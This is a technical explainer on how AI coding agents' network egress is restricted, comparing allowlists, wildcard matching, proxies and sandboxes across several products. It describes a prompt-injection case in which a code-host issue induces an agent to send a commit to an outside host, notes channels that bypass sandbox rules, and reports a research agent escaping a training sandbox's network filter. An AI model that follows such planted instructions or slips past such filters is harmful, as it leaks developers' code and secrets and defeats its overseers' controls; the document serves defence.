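# Network egress policies for AI coding agents: localhost, package registries, the open web and internal services

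## What a coding agent uses the network for, and what can go wrong

A coding agent, such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, is a program that uses a large language model to do software work. It reads and edits a project's files and runs shell commands. Many of these commands open network connections, since most software projects depend on remote services for libraries, documentation, test data and code storage. An egress policy is a set of rules that determine which outbound connections are allowed, mostly based on their destination. It normally applies to a sandbox, an environment that limits which files, processes and network destinations a program can reach.

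### How the agent runs commands

The model only produces text, and a surrounding program, the harness, acts on that text. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this cycle in Codex. The harness sends the model the user's request and a list of available tools. The model returns either a final message or a tool call, typically a shell command. After a tool call, the harness runs the command, appends its output to the conversation and queries the model again, repeating this until the model returns a final message. A single request can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

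Unless the model runs on the developer's own machine, the harness has to connect to the provider's servers even when no command uses the network. It sends whatever a command prints to those servers with the next query. Because that output enters the same conversation as the user's instructions, a sentence in a downloaded file reaches the model in much the same way as a sentence from the developer, and the model may act on it.

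A shell command usually starts other programs. For example, `npm test` starts a test runner, which may start a web server, which may open a database connection. A program started by another is called a child process, and it normally inherits its parent's user account and environment variables. Developers often keep passwords and access tokens in those variables, and according to Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* (June 2026), sandboxed commands inherited them by default. Without a sandbox, the agent has the same access as the developer. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* says the agent can do whatever the user can do from the command line.

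Inheritance also makes a boundary possible. Wiesen explains in *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows* that the operating system starts each Codex command with reduced permissions, and every descendant process inherits those limits. OpenAI's *Sandbox* (June 2026) gives git, package managers and test runners as examples of such processes.

The obvious alternative is to have the developer approve each command, but a command such as `npm test` shows little about the programs it will run. Anthropic also argues in *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) that constant requests lead to "approval fatigue", in which people stop looking closely at what they approve. The company reports that sandboxing cut permission prompts by 84% in its internal use, but this figure doesn't measure how much harm the sandbox prevented.

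Some of an agent's connections bypass the command sandbox. Anthropic documented in October 2026 that Claude Code's built-in file and web tools run outside it, as do MCP servers, programs that offer tools to an agent through the Model Context Protocol. Bolin writes that MCP servers in Codex also run outside the sandbox and have to enforce their own restrictions. A rule about shell commands doesn't restrict these connections unless the whole agent runs inside an isolated environment.

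### Addresses, names and ports

Each connection discussed below goes to an IP address and a port. The IP address, such as 203.0.113.7, identifies a machine on a network, and the port is a number that identifies a program on that machine. Web servers commonly listen on port 443 and PostgreSQL databases on port 5432. People and configuration files mostly use hostnames, such as pypi.org, which are turned into IP addresses before the connection opens. This step is called name resolution and usually uses the Domain Name System (DNS). The same hostname can resolve to different addresses at different times, so a rule about names and a rule about addresses may treat the same connection differently.

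Some addresses work only locally. A loopback address, usually 127.0.0.1 with the hostname localhost, refers to the machine that uses it. A private address, such as any in 10.0.0.0/8, works only inside an organisation's or a home's network, so two companies can use the same one for different machines.

Agent sandboxes often use a proxy, a program that receives connections and forwards them, to enforce the network policy. Web addresses that begin with "https" use an encryption protocol called TLS. A proxy that relays a TLS connection can normally identify the hostname but can't read the contents.

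### The connections of one repair

Suppose a developer asks an agent to fix a failing test in an online shop whose checkout page shows the wrong total. Anthropic breaks a request like this into six steps: run the tests, read the error, search for the relevant source files, read them, edit them, and run the tests again. In a small, self-contained project, these steps need only a connection to the model, but a web application usually needs other connections too.

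The agent first has to reach its model provider. When the whole Claude Code process runs inside a sandbox, it needs access to api.anthropic.com or the address of another configured provider, plus two more hosts if the user signs in with an account, according to Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* (November 2026). *How the Codex CLI Agentic Loop Works in Detail* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that, as of April 2026, Codex's command-line version contacted chatgpt.com or api.openai.com, depending on how the user signed in, or an address on localhost when the model ran on the developer's machine.

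The first test run then fails because a library is missing. The agent uses npm, a package manager, to download it from a package registry, a server that distributes software libraries. Next the agent starts the shop's development server on localhost, port 3000, and requests the checkout page to reproduce the wrong total. The error points to a rounding function that changed in a recent release, so the agent opens the library's documentation on the web. One test compares totals against price records in a staging database, which the team uses for trials and reaches at a private address on the company network. Once the tests pass, the agent pushes its changes to the code host, a service such as GitHub that stores the project's repository, and opens a request for a colleague to review them.

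An egress policy can sort these connections into four kinds of destination:

- **The machine itself.** The development server belongs here, together with anything else that listens on localhost.
- **Package registries.** They are public, their operators are known, and almost every project needs them, but strangers write most of what they distribute.
- **The open web.** The documentation page is one address among millions, and the developer could not have listed it in advance.
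- **Internal services and private code.** The staging database and the company's repositories hold material that outsiders should not have, and they often accept the agent's connection because it carries the developer's credentials.

A coding agent also connects to its model provider, which falls outside the four categories of localhost, package registries, the open web and internal services. The agent can't work without this connection, so the practical choice is which provider to trust. Anthropic notes that prompts and the files the agent reads go to the provider with or without a sandbox.

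Code hosts pose a different problem because one hostname can serve several purposes. GitHub.com carries public documentation, downloadable software and a company's private repositories. In May 2026, the "Common dependencies" preset in OpenAI's *Agent internet access* listed github.com, gitlab.com and bitbucket.org alongside npmjs.org and pypi.org. This is convenient for a project that fetches libraries from all of them, but a policy based only on hostnames cannot distinguish a connection for a public library from one for the company's own code.

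### Three kinds of harm

The most familiar harm is exfiltration, where code, secrets or other data go to a destination that should not have them. Hostile content can also come in, either as malicious software in a package or as text that the agent follows as if it came from the user, which is called prompt injection. The third harm is an unwanted change to a system the agent can reach, such as deleted records, a changed setting or a release that nobody approved. Each of the six connections in the repair exposes the developer to a different mix of these harms.

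| Connection | What goes out | What comes in | What could change at the other end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Prompts, file contents, command output | Proposed commands | Little beyond usage and cost |
| Package registry | Requests for named packages | Code that will run on the machine | Published packages, if the agent holds a publishing credential |
| Development server | Test requests | Pages and error messages | The application's local data |
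| Documentation page | The request itself | Text by outside authors | Usually nothing |
| Staging database | Queries | Company records | Records that colleagues share |
| Code host | Commits and comments | Issues and other people's code | Branches and automated builds |

OpenAI illustrates the first two harms with a single example. A developer gives Codex the address of an issue, a bug report on a code host, and asks for a fix. The issue's description contains a short script, a complaint that it fails, and a request to run it and report the output. The script sends data from the project's most recent commit, the last saved set of changes, to an outside host. In the May 2026 version of the page, OpenAI wrote that Codex would run the script and leak the "last commit message". The programmer Simon Willison took the leaked data to be the commit itself, which is the better reading because the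 script's git command prints the changed lines of code along with the message. By September 2026, OpenAI had worded a Chinese edition of the page, *智能体互联网访问*, more cautiously, writing that the data may leak if the agent follows the instructions. OpenAI gives no figure for how often agents follow such instructions.

The attacker's instruction comes from the code host, on an issue page that the developer told the agent to read, while the data goes to a host unrelated to the task. A policy can hardly block the issue page without blocking the task, but it can block the unrelated host. The agent is still misled, but it can't send the commit there. This protection works only if the attacker can't collect data at a permitted destination. Anthropic warns that allowing a domain as broad as github.com can itself open a path for exfiltration, since outsiders can have accounts there too.

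OpenAI lists four risks on that page: prompt injection, exfiltration, malware or vulnerable code, and material under restrictive licences. It does not list effects on systems the agent can reach, perhaps because the page deals with tasks that run in OpenAI's cloud, away from a company's internal network. The omission would matter for an agent on a developer's laptop. Claude Code saves a snapshot of each file before editing it so that the developer can restore the earlier version, but Anthropic points out that these snapshots don't cover actions on databases, APIs and deployments.

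This kind of harm can happen without an attacker. Suppose the shop's test suite begins by emptying the database's tables, which is normal practice on a throwaway database, and the agent runs it against the staging database because the price records are there. Colleagues lose their data, even though the agent was only trying to run the tests and every connection was permitted. A destination rule can allow or block connections to the database, but it can't distinguish harmless queries from destructive ones. Blocking only the destructive ones requires permissions in the database itself, such as a read-only account for the agent.

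An agent can also exceed its limits while pursuing a task. *Tracekit Box* (Ghosh, 2026), a paper on running agents in small virtual machines, cites a case OpenAI reported in September 2026, in which a research agent in a training sandbox reached an outside chatbot through a channel the network filter did not cover. The operators had assumed the filter covered every way out. Ghosh's remedy is to give the virtual machine no network card, so that data can leave only through channels the host provides and checks.

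### Why file limits and network limits depend on each other

A sandbox can restrict an agent's access to files, network destinations or both. Anthropic argued in October 2025 that either restriction fails without the other. If an agent manipulated by an attacker can read the developer's files and connect anywhere, it can send out SSH keys, which give access to remote machines. If only the network is restricted, the agent can alter files that programs outside the sandbox later load and trust. Those programs have no network restrictions, so the agent can use them to reach destinations blocked by the policy.

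The first half of the argument matters especially because sandboxes for coding agents tend to restrict writing much more than reading. Claude Code's sandbox was off by default in October 2026. When a user turns it on, commands may write only to the project and a few other directories, but they may read almost the entire computer, including credential files, unless the user blocks access. Anthropic supplies no built-in list of credentials to protect. According to a page by Wiesen that was current in August 2026, Codex's default mode also allows reading nearly everywhere, limits writing to the workspace and gives no internet access. There are good reasons to allow such broad reading, since compilers and test runners read files from all over a system. Preventing secrets from leaving the computer therefore depends mostly on network rules.

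Some users care only about where commands connect and find file limits a nuisance. For them, Claude Code has had a setting since version 2.1.216 that turns file isolation off and leaves network isolation on. Anthropic warns that a command could then prepare files that widen its own access on the next run, and advises using the setting only for workloads that the user trusts not to do so. Locking the list of permitted domains reduces this risk but does not remove it, because the lock applies only to commands inside the sandbox. Anthropic also keeps the setting out of a project's own settings files, so a newly downloaded repository cannot turn file isolation off.

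Both limits together protect less than Anthropic first claimed. The 2025 announcement described a successful prompt injection inside the sandbox as "fully isolated". By November 2026 Anthropic was warning that any setup with permitted egress can still leak data the agent can read, and any setup with a writable project can still damage the code. The later statement is more accurate. The agent could not have repaired the checkout page without a writable project and several open connections.

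## Rules by destination: access levels, allowlists and name matching

Repairing the checkout page took several connections, and an egress policy uses rules to separate those from connections the task doesn't need. Each rule pairs a destination, such as pypi.org, with one of three outcomes: allow the connection, refuse it, or ask a person or a reviewing program to decide when the agent tries to connect. Products differ mostly in how they treat a destination that no rule mentions and in which hostnames a rule covers.

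### Allow, refuse or ask

A blocked connection can look like any other network fault to the program that opened it. Docker's *Network policies* (November 2026) lists an HTTP 403 response, a failed connection and other service errors as possible signs, and advises checking the message for the host involved. An agent could easily mistake the block for a bug in the code it is repairing. When GitHub's Copilot cloud agent is blocked, a warning on the pull request shows reviewers the blocked address and the command that tried to reach it, according to GitHub (July 2026).

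Docker's sandboxes run an agent in a virtual machine on the developer's computer. When a request needs approval, it fails while Docker asks the developer. Only later requests can succeed, so the agent has to try again, according to Docker's *Organization network access policies* (November 2026). Docker's *Policy concepts* (October 2026) explains that an approved destination stays open after the task ends, until the developer removes the rule, whereas approval of an MCP tool call covers only that call. NVIDIA's *Approve or Deny Agent Network Requests* describes a similar process in OpenShell, the company's sandbox software, which blocks a request to an unlisted destination and then shows it to the operator in a terminal.

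Most internet destinations will never appear in any rule, so the default matters more than any single entry. A deny-by-default policy refuses any connection that no rule permits, while an ask-by-default policy refers every unlisted destination to a decision-maker. Both rely on an allowlist, a list of permitted destinations. A denylist instead lists the forbidden destinations and allows everything else. Docker's sandboxes used this approach by default in March 2026, when, according to Docker, the policy blocked private networks, localhost and cloud metadata services and left the internet open.

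That default protected a company's internal machines but did little against exfiltration, because anyone can register a new domain that no denylist contains. Gaps in a denylist are also harder to notice because they don't break anything, whereas a gap in an allowlist makes a download fail.

Ask by default effectively refuses unlisted requests when nobody is there to answer the prompt. Otherwise, it protects only as well as the person answering can judge an unfamiliar hostname. Docker calls its Balanced preset "default deny", but it is ask by default in the terms used here, because an unlisted request prompts the developer for approval, according to Docker's *Local policy* (November 2026). An organisation can impose a stricter policy, under which Docker refuses unlisted destinations outright.

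An empty allowlist can block everything or allow everything, depending on the product. With Codex on the developer's own machine, a list without any allow entries blocks every domain, according to OpenAI's *Permissions* (July 2026). On Blaxel, a company that hosts sandboxes, an empty list allows everything the user has not forbidden, according to its undated documentation. On Docker's hosted platform in November 2026, an empty list blocked everything for new accounts but still allowed everything for accounts that predated this default.

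### Access levels in six products

Vendors offer ready-made access levels because finding the right domains can take trial and error, as OpenAI acknowledges. Anthropic's *Configure cloud environments* describes four levels for Claude Code sessions that run on Anthropic's machines. Kiro, a coding agent from Amazon Web Services, has three levels plus a custom list. GitHub's *Network Permissions* covers GitHub Agentic Workflows, which run coding agents as automated jobs on a repository. The middle levels mostly allow access to package registries and other common development services.

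| Product | Documentation | Levels | Default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex cloud | OpenAI, May 2026 | Off, or On with one of three lists: None (empty, for the user to fill), Common dependencies, All | Off, after a setup phase with full access |
| Claude Code cloud environments | Anthropic, July 2026 | None, Trusted, Full, or Custom (the user's list, with or without the default list) | Trusted |
| GitHub Copilot cloud agent | GitHub, July 2026 | Firewall with or without a recommended allowlist, plus custom entries; firewall off | Firewall on, with the recommended allowlist |
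| Kiro on the web | Kiro, October 2026 | Connections access only, Common dependencies, Open internet, or a custom list | Not named |
| Docker sandboxes on the developer's machine | Docker, November 2026 | Locked Down, Balanced, Open | None; the user chooses |
| GitHub Agentic Workflows | GitHub, June 2026 | No access, basic infrastructure, or selected domains and ecosystems; firewall off | Basic infrastructure |

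Codex cloud has the strictest default in the table, but it applies only during the agent phase, when the model issues commands. During the earlier setup phase, scripts that install dependencies can reach the whole internet. Claude Code's cloud sessions and Copilot leave package registries open while the agent works. That suits the shop repair, where the agent discovered a missing library only after running the tests. Under Codex's default, the developer would have had to install that library in the setup script or change the access level.

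The same label can mean different things in different products. In Codex cloud, None is a starting point for users who have turned on internet access and want to add domains one by one, while in Claude Code it turns off network access for the session. Docker's products also differ in how the preset is chosen. Docker asks the user to choose one on a developer's machine, but in November 2026 its hosted platform applied Open to new sandboxes unless someone had changed the account's settings.

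An access level also covers only certain processes. GitHub states that Copilot's firewall applies to programs the agent starts through its Bash tool, but not to MCP servers or the setup steps that a repository defines. GitHub also warns that sophisticated attacks may bypass the firewall. For Codex on the developer's machine, OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* (May 2026) describes one setting that gives commands network access and a second, off by default, that enforces a list of domains. If only the first is on, commands can connect anywhere, even if the configuration file contains a list.

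### What "no network access" leaves open

Claude Code's None level is meant to block outbound access "through the session's network", but three channels don't use that network. Claude Code can still reach Anthropic's API. Git commands and other GitHub operations go through a separate proxy that ignores the access level. MCP connectors, which link a session to outside services, send their traffic through Anthropic's servers.

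Anthropic also restricts the GitHub channel by letting the agent push only to the session's current working branch and send API requests only to repositories that the user has attached to the session. These limits stop the agent from writing to a stranger's repository, but if the attached repository is public, a push still publishes whatever the commit contains, even at the None access level. Anthropic advises users to remove connectors they don't need. This matters more than any domain list at None, because connectors are then the main route to other companies' services.

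Docker's Locked Down preset once seemed stricter. In May 2026 and again in August, Docker wrote in an earlier version of *Local policy* that the preset blocked all outbound traffic, including traffic to model providers such as api.anthropic.com.

In the November version, by contrast, Locked Down has no allow rules of its own, but rules from a kit still apply. A kit is a package that defines how Docker installs and runs a particular agent. The Claude Code kit printed in Docker's *Kits* in May 2026 includes api.anthropic.com, so Claude Code should reach its provider even under Locked Down. The behaviour may not have changed, because the August version also mentioned that kits could add rules. Docker likewise wrote in September 2026 that a deny-all default in its cloud sandboxes still permits the destinations in an agent's kit.

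Both products let the agent connect to its model even at their narrowest level. Docker allows the connection through an ordinary rule, which the user can see in the policy and override with a deny rule, while no access level in Claude Code's cloud blocks it. Kiro's name for its narrowest level, "Connections access only", is more accurate than either company's label, since the agent can still clone repositories and open pull requests.

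GitHub Agentic Workflows has a setting that denies "all network access", but it also gives each agent a built-in list of domains for signing in and running. GitHub doesn't explain how the two combine. The built-in list presumably still applies, since a workflow that couldn't reach its model would be useless.

### Which hosts a name covers

Hostnames are hierarchical and read from right to left. The host prod.packages.contoso.corp is a subdomain of packages.contoso.corp, which is a subdomain of contoso.corp. Whoever controls a domain can create any name below it. A pattern such as `*.example.com` matches the subdomains of example.com, but products differ on whether it also matches the root domain, example.com itself.

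| Product and date | `example.com` | `*.example.com` | Other form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex on the developer's machine, May 2026 | That host only | Subdomains, not the root | `**.example.com`: root and subdomains |
| Docker, October 2026 | That host only | One level of subdomain, not the root | `**.example.com`: subdomains at any depth |
| Claude Code cloud, July 2026 | That host only | Every subdomain | |
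| Kiro, October 2026 | That host only | | `.example.com`: root and all subdomains |
| GitHub Copilot, July 2026 | Root and subdomains | | A full URL, which limits the path |
| GitHub Agentic Workflows, June 2026 | Root and subdomains | Root and subdomains | |

GitHub uses the entry `packages.contoso.corp` as an example for Copilot. Contoso is a fictional company, and this host might hold its internal software packages. The same entry gives different results in three products.

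| Requested host | Copilot | Codex on the developer's machine | Docker |
|---|---|---|---|
| packages.contoso.corp | Match | Match | Match |
| prod.packages.contoso.corp | Match | No match | No match |
| artifacts.contoso.corp | No match | No match | No match |

The third host fails everywhere because it is a sibling of packages.contoso.corp, not a subdomain of it. To include the second host, a Codex user would write `**.packages.contoso.corp`, which also covers the root. A Docker user would keep the original entry and add `*.packages.contoso.corp`. If Contoso later created eu.prod.packages.contoso.corp, the Codex pattern would cover it, but the Docker user would need two asterisks because one matches only a single level.

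In May 2026, Codex by default blocked hostnames that resolved to private addresses, even if they were on the allowlist. Internal hosts such as packages.contoso.corp often resolve to private addresses, so a company that tests its allowlist only with public hosts would miss this.

OpenAI doesn't say how Codex cloud treats subdomains. Its preset includes pythonhosted.org, while Python's package manager downloads files from files.pythonhosted.org, so a bare domain name probably covers its subdomains. GitHub explicitly states its rule for Agentic Workflows, but also says that an entry for github.com allows raw.githubusercontent.com, which belongs to a different domain, so some other rule must permit that host. Users of Docker's local sandboxes don't have to guess, because a command documented in August 2026 reports whether the current policy would allow a given host.

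Copilot's broad matching poses little risk to Contoso, because the company controls every name under its own domain. It is riskier on a domain shared by many customers. As of version 0.35.0, Docker's Balanced preset allowed `*.blob.core.windows.net`, which matches every storage account on Microsoft's Azure Blob Storage. The pattern therefore covers other customers' storage as well as the company's. An entry for the company's own account would avoid this, but only if the policy doesn't also contain the wildcard.

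According to NVIDIA's *Policy Schema Reference* (2026), OpenShell will not load a policy that contains a bare `*` or a pattern as broad as `*.com`. Codex accepts `*` as an allow rule for every public host, with a warning to treat it as broad network access.

### Ports and address ranges

A rule can also name a port. In Docker, `example.com` covers every port on that host, while `example.com:443` covers only port 443. A policy could allow access to a staging server's website without allowing access to the database on the same machine. OpenShell requires a port in every entry. As of July 2026, Codex stripped simple port numbers from its patterns before comparing them, so adding one apparently didn't narrow the rule.

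For destinations with no useful name, Docker and the hosting company Vercel accept address ranges in CIDR notation, which combines an address with the number of leading bits that must match. An IPv4 address has 32 bits. The range 10.0.0.0/8 fixes the first eight, covering all 16.8 million addresses that begin with 10, while 192.168.1.0/24 covers 256. Vercel recommends ranges for private networks and unencrypted traffic, and points out that they don't enforce domain rules. A permitted range allows access to every site at those addresses, whatever its name.

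### When rules conflict

Wildcards and ranges overlap, so a single connection can match both an allow rule and a deny rule. In Docker, Codex, OpenShell and GitHub Agentic Workflows, the deny rule takes precedence. Docker's *Policies* (May 2026) adds that this holds "regardless of specificity". For example, if Contoso allows `packages.contoso.corp` and denies `*.contoso.corp`, Docker blocks `packages.contoso.corp` even though the allow rule is more specific.

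Someone who wants to block a whole domain except for one host should therefore allow that host and leave the rest of the domain off the list, rather than write a deny rule for the domain. An allow rule can make an exception to the default refusal but not to a deny rule. Codex builds this distinction into its syntax by accepting the global `*` only in allow rules.

Codex's file rules work the opposite way from its hostname rules. In July 2026, a file rule for a narrower path overrode one for a broader path, so a user could block the Documents folder but allow access to a single project inside it. Hostname exceptions written the same way will never take effect.

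Letting deny rules override allow rules helps because rules may come from the user, an administrator and an agent's kit, and nobody reads them all together. The order of the rules then doesn't matter, and a new allow rule can't quietly cancel an older deny rule. Rules that require approval rank between the two. When several of an organisation's policies allow a destination and one of them requires approval, Docker asks for approval. In May 2026, Claude Code applied its rules about which tools the agent may use in the same order, checking deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules.

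Allow rules are cumulative, so adding a stricter list to a looser one doesn't restrict access. If a user of Docker's hosted platform selects Balanced alongside Open, the sandbox can still reach every destination that no deny rule blocks, because Open already permits them. To restrict access, the user has to remove the looser list or write deny rules. GitHub Agentic Workflows has a separate field for removing destinations, either a single domain or all the hosts of one programming language.

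Docker's default policy of March 2026 made an exception to this order by skipping the check against blocked address ranges for hosts that the user had explicitly allowed. This saved time, but it was safe only if an allowed name never resolved to a blocked address, and whoever controls a name can change where it points. Checking the resolved address as well as the name fixes this.

### Limits on the path and the program

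A rule that covers the path as well as the hostname can often separate a public library from a company's own code on github.com, which a rule covering only the hostname can't do. The path is the part of a web address after the hostname, and on GitHub it begins with the repository owner's account name. GitHub's example for Agentic Workflows permits `https://github.com/githubnext/*`, which limits the agent to one account's pages. For Copilot, the entry `https://packages.contoso.corp/project-1/` permits that folder and everything below it, but not `/project-2` on the same host.

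Products differ in how they match paths as much as in how they match names. In Copilot, an entry with a path also matches everything below that path. In Docker's rules, `/repos` matches only that exact path, `/repos/*` adds one level, and `/repos/**` covers any depth.

If the only rule for a host is an allow rule with a path, Docker refuses every other path on that host. But if another rule allows the whole host, every path is open and adding an allow rule for one path has no effect. The Balanced preset allows code hosts, so a developer who uses it can't confine the agent to the company's repositories by adding a path rule. Starting from Locked Down and allowing only the company's paths would work, as long as the agent's kit doesn't allow the whole host.

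Such rules can also limit what the agent changes. One NVIDIA example lets the agent read from and write to GitHub's API so that it can propose changes. To keep the agent from approving them, the policy denies requests that submit reviews or alter branch protection, the settings that can require a review before code is merged.

A path rule can easily fail to match the addresses it is meant to cover. NVIDIA's example has one asterisk where real GitHub addresses have two parts, the owner and the repository. The rule works only if one asterisk can match both parts, which it could not under Docker's convention. Anyone who relies on a path rule should test it against a real address.

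Path rules can't tell requests apart when a service handles them all at the same address. Services that use GraphQL, a query language for APIs, often work this way and put the requested operation in the body of the message. OpenShell can read the operation and block specific ones, such as `deleteRepository`. For ordinary web requests, products such as Coder's Agent Firewall combine the host, the path and the HTTP method, which distinguishes reading from sending. Coder's *Rules Engine Documentation* shows all three on one line.

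A proxy can read the path on an encrypted connection only if it decrypts the traffic, and GitHub advises users to turn on decryption only when they need it. If a Docker rule depends on the path and the proxy can't inspect the connection, Docker blocks the connection. SSH, which git can use instead of HTTPS, has no paths, so only host rules apply to it.

OpenShell can also restrict which programs connect. Each entry in its policy pairs a set of destinations with a set of executable files. According to NVIDIA, a connection goes through only if the destination and the calling program appear in the same entry. In NVIDIA's full example, npm may read from the npm registry, and GitHub's command-line tool may read from GitHub's API, but neither may use the other's destination. A general download tool such as curl is in neither entry, so it cannot reach anything. A policy based only on destinations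 would let every program in the sandbox use both hosts.

The separation is weaker than it appears because both entries also include Node.js, which runs JavaScript. Node.js runs npm itself, the project's tests and any JavaScript in downloaded packages. OpenShell detects the same executable each time, so all of this code can reach both destinations. Removing Node.js from the GitHub entry would restore the separation, but JavaScript tools that need GitHub's API would stop working.

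## How a rule about names becomes a limit on connections

An operating system can't directly apply a rule such as "allow registry.npmjs.org", because network filters normally check packet headers, which don't contain hostnames. Packets are the small blocks in which data leaves a machine, and their headers give a source address, a destination address and usually two port numbers. When npm fetches the shop's missing library, it first looks up the registry's address. The headers of the packets it then sends to the registry give the destination only as an address, such as 203.0.113.7, and port 443.

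Agent sandboxes usually block every direct route out except one to an egress proxy. This program runs outside the sandbox, gets the hostname from the client, and forwards only the connections the policy permits. An administrator could instead look up every permitted name in advance and give the addresses to a firewall, which accepts or drops packets according to their headers. But the list would soon be wrong, because services change their addresses, and it would permit too much, because large hosting companies serve many unrelated sites from the same address.

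### One permitted and one refused request

Claude Code's local sandbox works this way, according to Anthropic (October 2026). Suppose the developer turns on the sandbox and adds registry.npmjs.org to the list of allowed domains, which starts empty. The agent then runs `npm install`.

1. Claude Code runs the proxy on the developer's machine, outside the sandbox, and starts the command inside it. On Linux, a tool called bubblewrap gives the command its own network namespace, which has separate interfaces, routes and loopback and no connection to the real network. On macOS, Apple's Seatbelt framework blocks every connection except the one to the proxy.
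2. Claude Code puts the proxy's address in environment variables such as `HTTPS_PROXY`.
3. npm reads the variable. Instead of looking up the registry's address, it sends the proxy a CONNECT request, which asks for a connection to registry.npmjs.org on port 443. On Linux, the request leaves the namespace through a Unix socket, a channel between programs on the same machine.
4. The proxy compares the hostname with the denied and allowed domains. The name is on the allowlist, so the proxy looks up its address.
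5. The proxy connects to that address and copies data in both directions. npm and the registry encrypt their exchange with TLS, so the proxy relays data it can't read.

In the fourth step, the proxy both checks the name and looks up its address, so npm never chooses an address. The proxy also refuses names that resolve only to certain local addresses, which matters mainly for internal services.

Suppose a script in the new library tries to reach stats.example.com through the proxy. The proxy finds no matching entry, and the command waits while Claude Code asks the developer. If the developer has set a strict allowlist, the proxy instead refuses at once. The script then receives an HTTP 403 response, and Claude Code names the refused host in the command's result so the model can see what went wrong. The proxy looks up a name only after it passes the allowlist, so a refused name shouldn't cause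 a lookup.

Many companies require outbound traffic to pass through their own proxy. Claude Code can check a connection against its allowlist and then forward it to that proxy. It can also replace its built-in proxy with one the company runs on the developer's machine, but its domain lists and approval prompts then no longer apply to traffic that goes through the replacement. An administrator who installs a logging proxy this way removes the filter unless the domain rules are added to the new proxy.

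### Cooperation and enforcement

The proxy variables are only a convention. curl, npm and git read them because their developers chose to support proxies, but other programs can ignore them. In Claude Code's sandbox, the variables make permitted connections work, and the namespace or Seatbelt blocks all others. Without the variables, npm couldn't reach the network to download packages, but nothing would leak. Removing the namespace instead would leave npm working but let any program that ignored the variables connect anywhere.

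Some products set proxy variables but don't block traffic that bypasses the proxy. Union, whose platform includes sandboxes, warns in *Networking* that its allowlist is "not a kernel-level firewall" and doesn't filter code that bypasses its proxies. It recommends the allowlist for a customer's own code, but for untrusted code it recommends blocking the network completely and copying in the necessary data beforehand. The stricter advice applies to a coding agent that installs packages or follows instructions in text from outsiders, because it runs code the developer didn't write.

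On the developer's machine, Codex has separate settings for network access and for its policy proxy. Once access is on, only the proxy limits destinations. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* (May 2026), the sandbox is enforced by Seatbelt on macOS and, on Linux, by bubblewrap and seccomp, which filters the requests a program makes to the kernel.

### Tools that fail even for permitted hosts

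Enforcement also stops harmless programs that don't support proxies. Anthropic lists plain SSH and most database drivers, the libraries programs use to connect to databases. In the shop repair, the driver for the staging database tries to look up the database's hostname and open a connection to port 5432, but it can do neither inside the namespace. Adding the host to the allowlist doesn't help, because the driver never contacts the proxy that checks the list.

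The error message helps identify why a connection failed. On Linux, a program that bypasses the proxy reports "Network is unreachable" or a failed name lookup. On macOS, it reports "Operation not permitted" or a failed lookup. A program that uses the proxy but asks for an unlisted host triggers a prompt or receives a 403. Adding the host to the allowlist fixes the 403 but doesn't help a program that bypasses the proxy, so a developer who misses the difference could keep adding hosts without effect.

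UDP tools fail for a further reason. An ordinary CONNECT request asks for a TCP connection, which carries a continuous stream of data, whereas UDP sends separate packets without first opening a connection. Claude Code's sandbox blocks all outbound UDP, as well as ICMP, the protocol `ping` uses. Blocking UDP also stops HTTP/3, the newest version of the web's protocol, although programs that support it can usually fall back to an older version over TCP.

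SOCKS5, another proxy protocol, can carry a wider range of traffic. In May 2026, Codex's policy proxy offered SOCKS5 by default once a user turned the proxy on, and it allowed UDP over it. But a program has to support SOCKS5 to use it, and many database drivers don't.

Claude Code specifically routes git over SSH through the proxy. This works on Linux if the policy allows the code host on port 22. On macOS it fails because the tunnel can't authenticate to the proxy, and Anthropic advises switching the repository to HTTPS. For database tools, Anthropic advises running the command outside the sandbox. The test script needs to reach only one port on one machine, but outside the sandbox it has no file or network limits. The agent may be able to edit that script, so Anthropic suggests a rule that requires the developer's approval before each run.

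These failures can be hard to diagnose. In *Codex internet access not working*, a thread on OpenAI's community forum, two users of Codex cloud describe tests that couldn't connect to outside services. One had put api.openai.com on the allowlist but still got an error meaning no route existed. The setup phase had downloaded packages without trouble. Someone replied that Node.js's built-in function for web requests wasn't using the proxy variables, but the second user had already configured a proxy explicitly and seen no change. curl, which normally reads the variables, failed too, so missing proxy support can't easily explain the whole case. Nobody in the thread found the cause.

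Network problems also affect whether people use sandboxes at all. Before building a sandbox for macOS, Prasakis (*SideKernel*, 2026) surveyed users of coding agents. Of 33 current or former sandbox users, eight had trouble with ports, localhost or networking. The only complaint as common was having to set everything up from scratch. Prasakis recruited respondents through personal and university contacts and treats the results as anecdotal.

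### Firewall rules for the agent's own account

A firewall can help if it is used only to force traffic through the proxy, because it then needs just the proxy's address. *Steerability via constraints* (Winninger, 2026) describes a design that runs the agent under a separate user account on Linux. The kernel can identify which account sent a packet, so the firewall can restrict the agent without affecting the developer's programs.

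The design has two sets of rules for this account. A permanent set drops packets to private addresses and to the address range of Tailscale, a private networking service. A second set, active during a session, rejects all traffic except to the proxy. The proxy accepts only CONNECT requests for port 443 and refuses hosts outside a short allowlist that includes PyPI and GitHub. The staging database's private address and its port, 5432, would each be enough to block a connection.

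The proxy's address is in 10.0.0.0/8, which the permanent rules block. Winninger adds an exception for the proxy to the machine's main rules. But in Linux's firewall, as in the domain policies of the previous section, a rule that drops a packet overrides a rule elsewhere that accepts it, so the permanent rules need their own exception. A mistake here would cut the agent off from the proxy but wouldn't expose anything.

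Winninger argues that account rules are firmer than bubblewrap's because they apply whatever the agent does inside its namespace. However, they cover only work that runs under the agent's own account. If a background service under another account acts on the agent's requests, its connections fall outside the rules, so the design also needs limits on which services the agent can reach. Winninger does not cover attacks that take over the developer's or administrator's account.

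The paper calls the system a prototype and recommends replacing its network parts with NVIDIA's OpenShell. The paper's only experiment measures how well a small model finds hidden flaws in code, so it provides no evidence about the firewall.

Anthropic is apparently trying a similar approach on Windows. Grida's *Sandbox Runtime (srt)*, a third-party guide to the package behind Claude Code's sandbox, describes an early Windows version that uses a dedicated local account and a filter on outbound traffic. In October 2026, Claude Code itself still ran commands on Windows without a sandbox, unless the user ran it inside WSL2, Microsoft's Linux environment.

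### A virtual machine with one exit

Docker puts the whole agent in a microVM, a small virtual machine with its own kernel. The agent has administrator rights inside the microVM, but Docker runs the network filter on the host, where those rights don't apply. Docker's *Isolation layers* (November 2026) says all outbound TCP traffic passes through the host's proxy. UDP is off by default, and Docker blocks ICMP. Name lookups go to an internal resolver that also applies the policy.

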